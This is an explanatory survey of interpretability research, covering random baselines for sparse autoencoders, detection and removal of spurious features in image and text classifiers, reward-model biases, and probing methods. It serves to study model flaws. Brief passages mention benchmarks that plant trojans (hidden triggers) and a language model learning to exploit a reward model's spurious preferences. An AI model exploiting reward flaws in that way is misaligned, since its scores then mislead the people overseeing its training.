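Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started with artificial data for which they had the answer. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 units, and measured how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations:

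explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

They also checked how many of the true directions each SAE had found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.

When every direction was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. In BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a similarity above 0.8 with any unit. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of units active for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit left training less room to settle on a different solution.

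They then made some directions much more common than others, as in real language models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The uneven frequency of the directions helps explain the gap between those two figures. In the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common direction appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The most common 9% of directions accounted for nearly 60% of all occurrences, while the rarest 57% accounted for only about 1.4%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the directions and lose little accuracy, which is a serious fault if someone wants to use the SAE to find rare behaviour, such as deception.

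The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, which is unrealistic. On another benchmark, where the directions were correlated, TopK again came closest to the true ones. But TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where SAEs with random parts came about as close to matching it as to matching the other types.

For those experiments, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each unit is on a given input, and a decoder, which contains the units' directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

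- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each unit responds are random. The decoder learns, and so does the threshold for activity.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.

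They scored interpretability much as Heap and colleagues had, by having an AI model use a description of a unit to predict which texts activate it. For sparse probing, they picked the single unit that best separated texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it classified new texts. For causal editing, they copied some units' values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the city's language.

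The headline results look very bad for SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But each figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure. The full results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma are more mixed:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
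| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across both models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons do not show that the scores were equal.

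### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder did best on interpretability and editing, but it is not very random. A direction d that has moved as far as the rule allows from its random start r is

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u can be any direction at right angles to r. If u is a concept's true direction, the unit reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore bring every unit about 30 times closer to a useful direction than chance would.

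Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any random start having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given true direction is practically zero, so no soft-frozen unit can match that direction exactly. The calculation does not rule out a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough for a successful edit.

They also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, a unit can reach a similarity of only 0.31 with a direction at right angles to its start, yet the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This small drop does not settle the objection, because even the small amount of learning allowed at 0.95 made a large difference. A fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start scored 0.56 on editing and explained 43% of the variance, compared with 69% at the limit of 0.95.

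The baselines with a fully frozen encoder or decoder avoid this objection, but each still has a part that learns. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when units are active. The encoder determines this, and it learns freely when only the decoder is frozen, so the frozen-encoder baseline is the better one for those two measures. Only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. On probing it scored 0.64, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing but clearly below the fully trained SAE's 0.72.

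For editing, the frozen decoder is the better baseline, because an edit works by adding and removing directions. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The frozen decoder scored only slightly higher, at 0.55. In the other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs because those SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than no edit.

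The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong. The evidence against the probing score is stronger. With another type of SAE, JumpReLU, a decoder of random directions scored 0.702 and the trained SAE 0.704, so a good probing score is no evidence that an SAE's directions are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. The best of 73,728 units will probably fit the concept by luck, which is the same problem as in the salmon example. They present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a judgment of SAEs, and recommend looking at the gap between an SAE and its baselines on each measure separately.

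Later work gives another reason to distrust reconstruction scores. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether units in TopK SAEs stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. When they raised the limit on active units from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the share of rare units that stayed active fell from about 65% to 50%. They did not compare these SAEs with random ones, so it is unclear how much of the remaining stability comes from training.

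### Choosing a random baseline

Baselines differ in what they leave intact, and so in what a researcher can conclude from beating them.

| What is random | What stays the same | What beating the baseline suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All the network's weights | The inputs and the network's design | Training contributed to the result |
| All weights except the embeddings | The inputs and the learned embeddings | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
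| The training labels | The inputs and the training procedure | The result depends on how inputs relate to labels |
| The SAE's encoder or decoder | The trained network | Learning that part of the SAE improves the result |

The baseline in the geography experiment kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison measured what the later layers added and left out the geographic information that training had already put in the embeddings. Measuring the overall contribution of training would require randomising the embeddings too.

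Random weights should also be similar in scale to the trained weights. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights matching the mean and variance of the trained weights resembled the trained models more closely than networks with their original starting weights did. If the scales differ, a method might seem to detect learning when it only detects that training made the weights larger.

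*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating a layer's activations at random, which takes little compute because it requires no retraining. Rotation mixes the neurons together but keeps all the information. It is a good baseline for a claim about a single neuron, which should no longer hold after the rotation. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated direction.

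Beating a random network is a weak test. In the X-ray classifier, a unit that responds to any thin bright line could beat a random baseline as easily as a true drain detector. To test whether the classifier learned to rely on drains because they predicted the diagnosis, it would be more useful to compare it with a second classifier trained on X-rays in which drains are equally common in patients with and without a collapsed lung.

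## Spurious features and how to detect them

Comparing the X-ray classifier with one trained on balanced images only makes sense if somebody already suspects that the classifier relies on the drains. Often nobody suspects the relevant feature. Spurious features are therefore a demanding test for explanations, which are most valuable when they point to a cue the user had not thought of.

### What counts as spurious

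*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious feature more exactly as one that encodes the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the task's data. Correlation with the label alone therefore does not make a feature spurious.

The word "wonderful" predicts that a film review is positive, but praise is what the task is about. Some definitions miss this. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, count an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label whenever it changes the label's probability:

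P(label | attribute) ≠ P(label)

Taken literally, this would make the edge of a collapsed lung spurious, since it also predicts the diagnosis.

An unfair feature can have a real connection to the labels. Suppose a company trains a résumé screener on the decisions of managers who preferred men for years. Gender did influence those decisions, so the objection to using it is moral and legal. Conversely, a classifier may be wrong to rely on a scanner's text marking even if doing so treats no group unfairly.

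A feature can also be a real cause that the designer did not want the model to use. Old age raises the risk of pneumonia, and a network may be able to estimate age from the bones in a chest X-ray. A hospital might still want a reading based only on the lungs, because its doctors already take age into account. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks and colleagues, uses the term "unintended signals" for this reason. Such signals are a problem because nobody intended the model to use them, even if they predict the label well.

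### A tag, a snowy background and a scanner

If a hospital's tag happens to predict a child's age in X-rays of hands, it is plainly spurious. Pneumonia is a less clear case. *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes networks that were meant to detect pneumonia but could also predict which hospital system had made the scan, and the disease was more common in some hospitals than in others. A tag is then real evidence about the patient's risk, but it is still spurious for reading an X-ray because it carries no information about that patient's lungs. Muhumuza and Kalenzi point out that a classifier relying on the tag could fail at a clinic whose scanner stamps a different code or none.

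In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used an explanation method to show that a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. Snow and wolves do occur together in nature, so whether snow is a spurious feature depends on the task. It is spurious for naming the animal in a photograph, because a wolf on grass is still a wolf, but a network that predicts from landscape photographs where wolves live should use it.

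The scanner is the hardest case. Badgeley and colleagues found in 2019 that a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds. The choice of scanner then reflects what the staff saw when they examined the patient. A program that decides who needs attention first could sensibly use that information, but one that gives a second opinion should not, because it would only repeat the staff's suspicion. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* makes the same objection to "wiring" as a sign of an abnormal X-ray, because the wires show that a doctor suspected illness. Chest drains also have a real connection to collapsed lungs, but only through a doctor who has already made the diagnosis.

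The two hospital programs could train on identical images and labels, so no statistic computed from the data could show that the scanner is spurious for one and legitimate for the other. Someone who knows what each program is for has to decide. Simple rules are a poor substitute for that judgment. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) treats reliance on anything outside the box around an object as a sign of a spurious correlation. This rule works for the snow but would miss a chest drain, which lies over the lung. Ravuru and Srivastava searched automatically for spurious cues to toxicity in online comments, and one of the ten patterns they found was derogatory language, which is a large part of what makes a comment toxic.

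### Planting a known flaw

Adebayo and colleagues made models with known spurious features by contaminating the training data. They used hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They chose one class in each dataset and gave its images a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

A model can train on contaminated images and still not use the signal. The researchers therefore calculated a spurious score for each model. If j is the class that had the signal in training, then

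spurious score = P(prediction with the signal = j | prediction without the signal ≠ j)

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 hand X-rays without tags and puts 200 of them in the pre-puberty group, the one that had tags in training. The researchers exclude those 200, because a tag could not switch them to a class they are already in, and add a tag to the other 800. The score is the fraction of the 800 that switch to pre-puberty, so it is 0.9 if 720 switch and 0.05 if 40 switch. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. A model that scored 0.5 was neither, so the experiment covers only clear-cut cases.

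They tested three families of explanation methods:

- Feature attribution produces saliency maps. They used gradient maps, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image.
- Concept activation, in a version called TCAV, estimates how much a class depends on a concept that the user names and illustrates with examples.
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the model's performance on a given image.

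Three measures compare the explanations. The known-signal measure is the similarity between a spurious model's explanation of an image with the signal and the correct explanation, which marks only the signal. A good method scores high. The cause-for-concern measure applies when the user does not know about the signal and has only ordinary images. It compares a spurious model's explanations of those images with a normal model's. If they look alike, the user gets no warning. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' explanations of images that contain the signal. If those look alike, the user may wrongly conclude that the normal model also relies on the signal.

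For saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. They read 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are some of the results for hand X-rays:

| Measure | Gradient, tag | Guided backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
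| Cause for concern (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps showed a visible tag fairly well but failed on the blur, even when the researchers knew where to look. Guided backpropagation was the best method for detecting the known tag, but it also performed worst on false alarms. Both results fit the earlier finding that its maps resemble an edge detector's output, since a map that marks every sharp edge will mark a tag whether or not the network uses it.

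Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but their results support this less clearly. A similarity of 0.37 is weak by their own scale, so the gradient maps of spurious and normal models looked rather different even on images without tags. However, two normal models with different random seeds might differ just as much. Without that comparison, 0.37 could be either a warning sign or ordinary variation.

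When the researchers tested for each spurious feature specifically, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. Training-point ranking helped only if the user happened to choose an image with a tag and noticed that the top-ranked training images had tags too. One quality score for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, was better for spurious models, so it could give users false confidence.

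The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). A randomly chosen group received a warning about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
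|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the spurious model, and only when they had been given a warning. The explanations did help a little without one. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. But a rating of 3 means they were undecided, which would do little to keep a hospital from using the model. The ratings also look noisy, since people who had the warning but no explanations preferred the spurious model.

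The experiment's design remains more useful than the methods it tested. Those methods mostly needed the user to supply a concept or choose a revealing image. Adebayo and colleagues tried an early alternative that cuts images into segments and treats each as a candidate concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. Sparse autoencoders have since made it possible to list candidate units without naming a concept first. Language models can now propose suspicious patterns in text, and image generators can add or remove a suspected feature. Later benchmarks plant subtler flaws, including trojans, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

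### Do the explanations contain the answer?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some of these methods may be effective for unknown signals. They objected that Adebayo's measures are hard to interpret and use different units for different methods. In a toy test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.000.

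In their own test, a machine-learning classifier replaced the human user. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe, and noise across the whole image), they trained 100 image models that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds of model apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind. Its score was its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would score about 0.5.

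The idea comes from information theory. The loss of a perfect classifier would be

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of explanations differ. It is 0 bits if they are indistinguishable and 1 bit if they never overlap. Real classifiers usually fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

On pictures of simple 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98.7% accurate with heatmaps, 68–87% with training-point ranking and 57–72% with concepts. On flat shapes, ranking did best, at 80–89%. Most surprisingly, heatmaps also worked on 3D images that had no planted signal and belonged to a different class from the one with the signal. The classifier identified the spurious models from these heatmaps at least 98.4% of the time, although a person would see nothing unusual in them.

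These results do not contradict the human study. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether explanations contain information about a model's flaw, while Adebayo's participants had to notice the flaw. "Unknown" also means something different in this case, because Cardozo's classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the same planted signal. Nobody auditing a real X-ray model has 70 others with the same undiscovered flaw. A closer test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it recognises models that rely on noise. The experiments do show that explanations can contain useful information that people miss, at least for small networks and simple shapes.

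### Removing features by hand

Researchers can also test a claim about a spurious feature by removing the units that represent it. Marks and colleagues proposed a procedure called SHIFT for cases where a spurious feature predicts every training label. Their training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender.

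SHIFT first finds a circuit of SAE units that accounts for the classifier's accuracy. A person then inspects each unit and ablates those they judge irrelevant to the task. They can then train the classifier a little more on the same data. For a classifier built on the language model Pythia-70M, the circuit had 67 units. The researchers looked at the passages that activated each unit most and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 units irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

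They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched each person's profession, how often they matched the person's gender, and the classifier's accuracy on profession in the group where it did worst. If the answers don't depend on gender, they should match it about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
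|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen using the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is good evidence about the 55 units as a group. The classifier's reliance on gender depended mostly on them, and it could still classify professions without them. Marks and colleagues judged the units without using labels from the balanced set, so they could not choose units based on how well the result turned out.

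Choosing units at random would probably have worked much worse. Only 12 of the 67 units were judged relevant, so a random 12 would have included about two of them (12 × 12/67 ≈ 2.1), and the classifier would probably have lost most of its information about professions. The paper does not include this comparison, which would have been worth making because random attention heads worked surprisingly well in Wang and Veitch's experiments.

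The result is much weaker evidence about any single unit. Some of the 55 may have had nothing to do with gender, and some may have been useful for predicting profession. Further training raised accuracy on profession by almost five points, which suggests that the ablation had removed something the task needed. The test was also not blind, because Marks and colleagues had built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for, although SHIFT does not require anyone to know the unwanted signal in advance. *Aligned Training* (2026) explains that SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), later turned the procedure into a score for how cleanly an SAE separates a spurious concept from the intended one.

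Removal can also appear to succeed when it has not. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes experiments on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. Methods that erase a concept's direction left information about the background that a more complex probe could detect but a linear probe could not. For example, suppose a number in the activation is always 0 for land backgrounds, and +1 or −1 equally often for water. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe learns nothing from it, but squaring the number separates the two backgrounds perfectly. The network may therefore still be using a feature even if a linear probe finds nothing after removal.

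The paper's own method penalises reliance on a concept and allows the network to keep representing it. The penalty is part of the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × average of ν²

Here ν is the estimated effect of the unwanted concept on the output, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The X-ray classifier could still detect chest drains as long as they did not affect the diagnosis. When the researchers penalised reliance on SAE units that an AI judge had scored as spurious, accuracy on the worst-performing group of chest X-rays rose to its ceiling. This is strong evidence that the method works in that setup, but weaker evidence that the judge described each unit correctly, for the same reason as with SHIFT.

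### Medical images

*RoentMod* (2025) sorts methods for finding shortcuts in medical images into heatmaps, direct tests of a suspected attribute, and counterfactual editing, in which a generative model changes one thing in an image. For example, a researcher could add signs of a collapsed lung to a healthy X-ray, without adding a drain, and check whether the classifier detects them. This test resembles Adebayo's spurious score but uses realistic changes.

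However, the generator may have learned the same correlations as the classifier. If most diseased lungs in its training data appeared with tubes and wires, it may add those too, and the edit will no longer isolate the disease. An earlier tool, RadEdit, reduces this problem by having a person draw the region to edit.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) combines counterfactual images with feedback from a teacher. The method outperformed competing methods on five datasets, including cases where the source of the spurious correlation was unknown. It still depends on expert judgement, because the teacher has to know which changes matter.

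Finding a suspicious component is easier than showing that it matters. Besides the attention head described earlier, Muhumuza and Kalenzi found heads in two other image networks that also attended to the corner, in 80% and 88% of X-rays. After the original network was trained on X-rays, its head still attended to the corner in 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the head persisted because the text remained useful, but it could also have persisted because the classifier never used its output. In a second classifier, ablating the head changed only one diagnosis in 200. An auditor who treated such heads as proof of a shortcut would have flagged every network in the study.

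### Text classifiers

Ravuru and Srivastava distinguish more carefully between patterns that correlate with a label and patterns that a classifier relies on. Their system, UNMASK, uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that predict a label, using a statistical correction to limit the expected share of false discoveries. It then tests those patterns again on separate data.

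It then checks whether the classifier uses each pattern. One language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another checks the rewriting. The effect is

Δp = p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text)

A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by a significant and large enough amount. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

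One experiment used classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK found ten patterns in the data, including words such as "never", which often appear in contradictions. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough training, relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although the odds of contradiction were about ten times as high when it was present. A strong correlation in the data is therefore poor evidence that a model uses a pattern.

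On film reviews, UNMASK tested 13 strongly predictive word patterns and found that the classifiers relied on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the check works, because words of praise are a legitimate part of the task. The classifiers surely do respond to such words, but the rewrites had to keep the sentiment, so they would probably replace "wonderful" with other praise. The result shows that those particular words did not matter beyond their meaning.

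The method cannot express a topic or a writing style as a simple rule, and a rewrite may change more than the pattern. When several patterns occur together, the language model removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate each one's importance.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to get higher scores. If the reward model relies on a spurious feature, the language model can learn to exploit that feature. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user among the features that reward models may score more highly than correctness.

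In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove reward models' preference for formatted text. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with headings, bold type and lists and one without. They found the ten SAE units whose activity differed most strongly and consistently within the pairs, and ablated them in six reward models. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points on easy comparisons, where the right answer has better formatting, and by 1.0 point when the formatting was the same.

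One would expect that pattern from removing a formatting shortcut, but most of the shortcut seems to remain. If style had no effect, a model should do about equally well on easy and hard comparisons. The gap between easy and hard comparisons averaged 42 points across the six models before the ablation and about 30 afterwards. Other aspects of style, such as length, may explain some of the remaining gap.

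Units identified in one reward model did not always have the same function in another. When Sun and colleagues ablated such units in a second model, Tulu, accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 28 points. But accuracy fell from 74% to 63% on comparisons with identical formatting, so the ablation had also damaged the model's judgement of content, which the hard comparisons alone would not have shown.

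Sun and colleagues conclude that effective removal requires an SAE, because a simpler method reduced overall accuracy to nearly chance. That method subtracted the same average difference from every activation, whether or not the answer had any formatting. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had more success with a gentler approach. If p is a direction of length 1 that represents the bias and h is an activation, they replaced h with

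h − (p · h)p

This removes only as much of the direction as the activation contains. It reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position, without significantly reducing accuracy on a general benchmark. The experiments did not include formatting, but the results make it doubtful that an SAE is always necessary.

An attempt to remove a spurious feature can reverse its effect. An older reward model favoured long answers to maths questions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to eliminate that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing a single direction did not eliminate two other biases, towards flattery and towards the writing style of particular language models. A search that assumes each spurious feature has its own direction could easily miss such biases.

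### Features nobody suspected

Testing a possible spurious feature is often fairly easy, but someone has to think of it first, which is the difficult part. To test for a blurred background, for example, one can blur some images and count how many predictions change. This requires no access to the network's internals, and it would have exposed the models that every saliency map in Adebayo's experiment missed.

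Some theoretical results still assume that researchers already suspect a particular spurious feature. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a method can recover the legitimate part of preference data if a proxy for the spurious variable is available. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes less. Its method finds the directions in which a model's weights changed most during fine-tuning, and under certain assumptions these reveal the spurious feature without any labels. The guarantee doesn't cover naturally occurring correlations, and a person still has to inspect the directions and decide whether they represent something spurious.

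*RewardExplainer* (2026) also searches without a fixed list of biases. It learns to explain a reward model from how the model's preferences change when the answers change, and uses the suspected biases to build corrective training data. It describes these biases in words, which suits length or flattery better than a faint pattern of noise.

Features that people cannot see are a problem for SAEs too. A unit might respond to slight blurring, but the images that activate it most could look unrelated to a radiologist, and to an AI judge that looks for the same things. Either might dismiss the unit as meaningless or label it after something visible that the images happen to share.

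Statistical corrections can limit the chance correlations that a wide search turns up, and ablation or editing can then exclude features that the model does not use. The remaining features are all ones the model uses, and most of them may be legitimate. Marks and colleagues had to inspect 67 units for one task, a choice between two professions, in a very small language model. A large model with many tasks could produce far too many candidates for experts to inspect, and an AI judge would help only if its verdicts were reliable.

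An empty result is also hard to interpret. In one part of a benchmark for reward models, UNMASK tested 95 candidate patterns and none survived. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the data may contain no surface cues, or may contain cues that their rules cannot express.

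## Whether a network contains and uses a concept

Finding a concept in a network's activations is not enough to show that the network uses it, whether the concept is spurious or legitimate. Papers often treat three different claims about this as one.

A concept is readable if a probe can predict it from the network's activations. The network represents the concept itself if some part of the network, such as a direction in activation space, encodes it separately from the concepts that usually accompany it. The network uses the concept if its output depends on it.

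A probe might read "France" from a language model's activation for the word "Paris" only because the activation identifies the city and the probe has memorised which cities are French. The probe would then succeed even if the model had no separate representation of countries. A model may also ignore information that a probe can find, as BERT seems to do with the boundaries of phrases.

### Probes and control tasks

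A linear probe estimates the probability that a concept is present from an activation h:

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the direction w and the number b until the probability is high for labelled examples of the concept and low for the rest. The network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on examples not used to train it. Some use a small neural network as the probe instead, because it can find concepts that do not lie along one direction. But it can also learn more of the task by itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network being studied.

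*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. The paper studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise the tag for each word. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

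| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good if we ignore how much the large one can memorise. A control task can therefore rule out the possibility that a high-scoring probe would have done nearly as well on meaningless labels, but it cannot show that the model uses parts of speech.

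*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy, a probe's accuracy on random tags, measures only the probe. Its own method scored 74% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although a separate test had indicated the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's figures support the objection. Their linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, with selectivities of 26.0 and 31.4. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracies of 71.2% and 65.2%. The probe was the same, so the difference came from the activations, probably because the first layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

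Control tasks are still used, and the better ones test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patches from early positions in the reasoning succeeded more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

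### From a probe to a sensitivity score

TCAV, the concept method in the experiments with planted hospital tags, turns a linear probe into a statement about the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, illustrate it with stripes and zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The direction at right angles to the boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v. If f(x) is the activation for image x, and h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of that activation, then the sensitivity is

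S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves a little way towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

If 80 of 100 zebra images have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. Any set of pictures yields a vector, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check ruled out "dotted" as an important concept for zebras in one layer.

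They also tested TCAV where the answer was approximately known. They wrote captions such as "cab" onto photographs and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then estimated how much each network relied on the picture from its accuracy on photographs without captions. TCAV scores followed that accuracy closely for cabs and for cucumbers. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps of the same networks picked the more important concept 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

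A TCAV score is closer to evidence of use than a probe's accuracy is, but it has two weaknesses. First, it measures how often a concept raises the class score, not by how much, so a concept that raises every zebra image's score by a trivial amount gets a perfect 1. Second, the concept vector can reflect whatever else the concept's example images have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the CEOs in the example images wore suits. Similarly, if every X-ray used to illustrate "chest drain" also shows a collapsed lung, a high score for "chest drain" may be due to the collapsed lung.

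### Removing a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses a concept, by deleting the concept and checking what the model could no longer do as well. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the model on the altered activations.

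They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Removing any directions may lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a comparison. Accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
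| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% (11%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92% (32%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 94% (86%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% (59%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% (59%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows show a concept that probes can read but the network does not use. Probes find phrase boundaries far more often than chance, yet removing that information slightly improves BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy barely correlated with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions.

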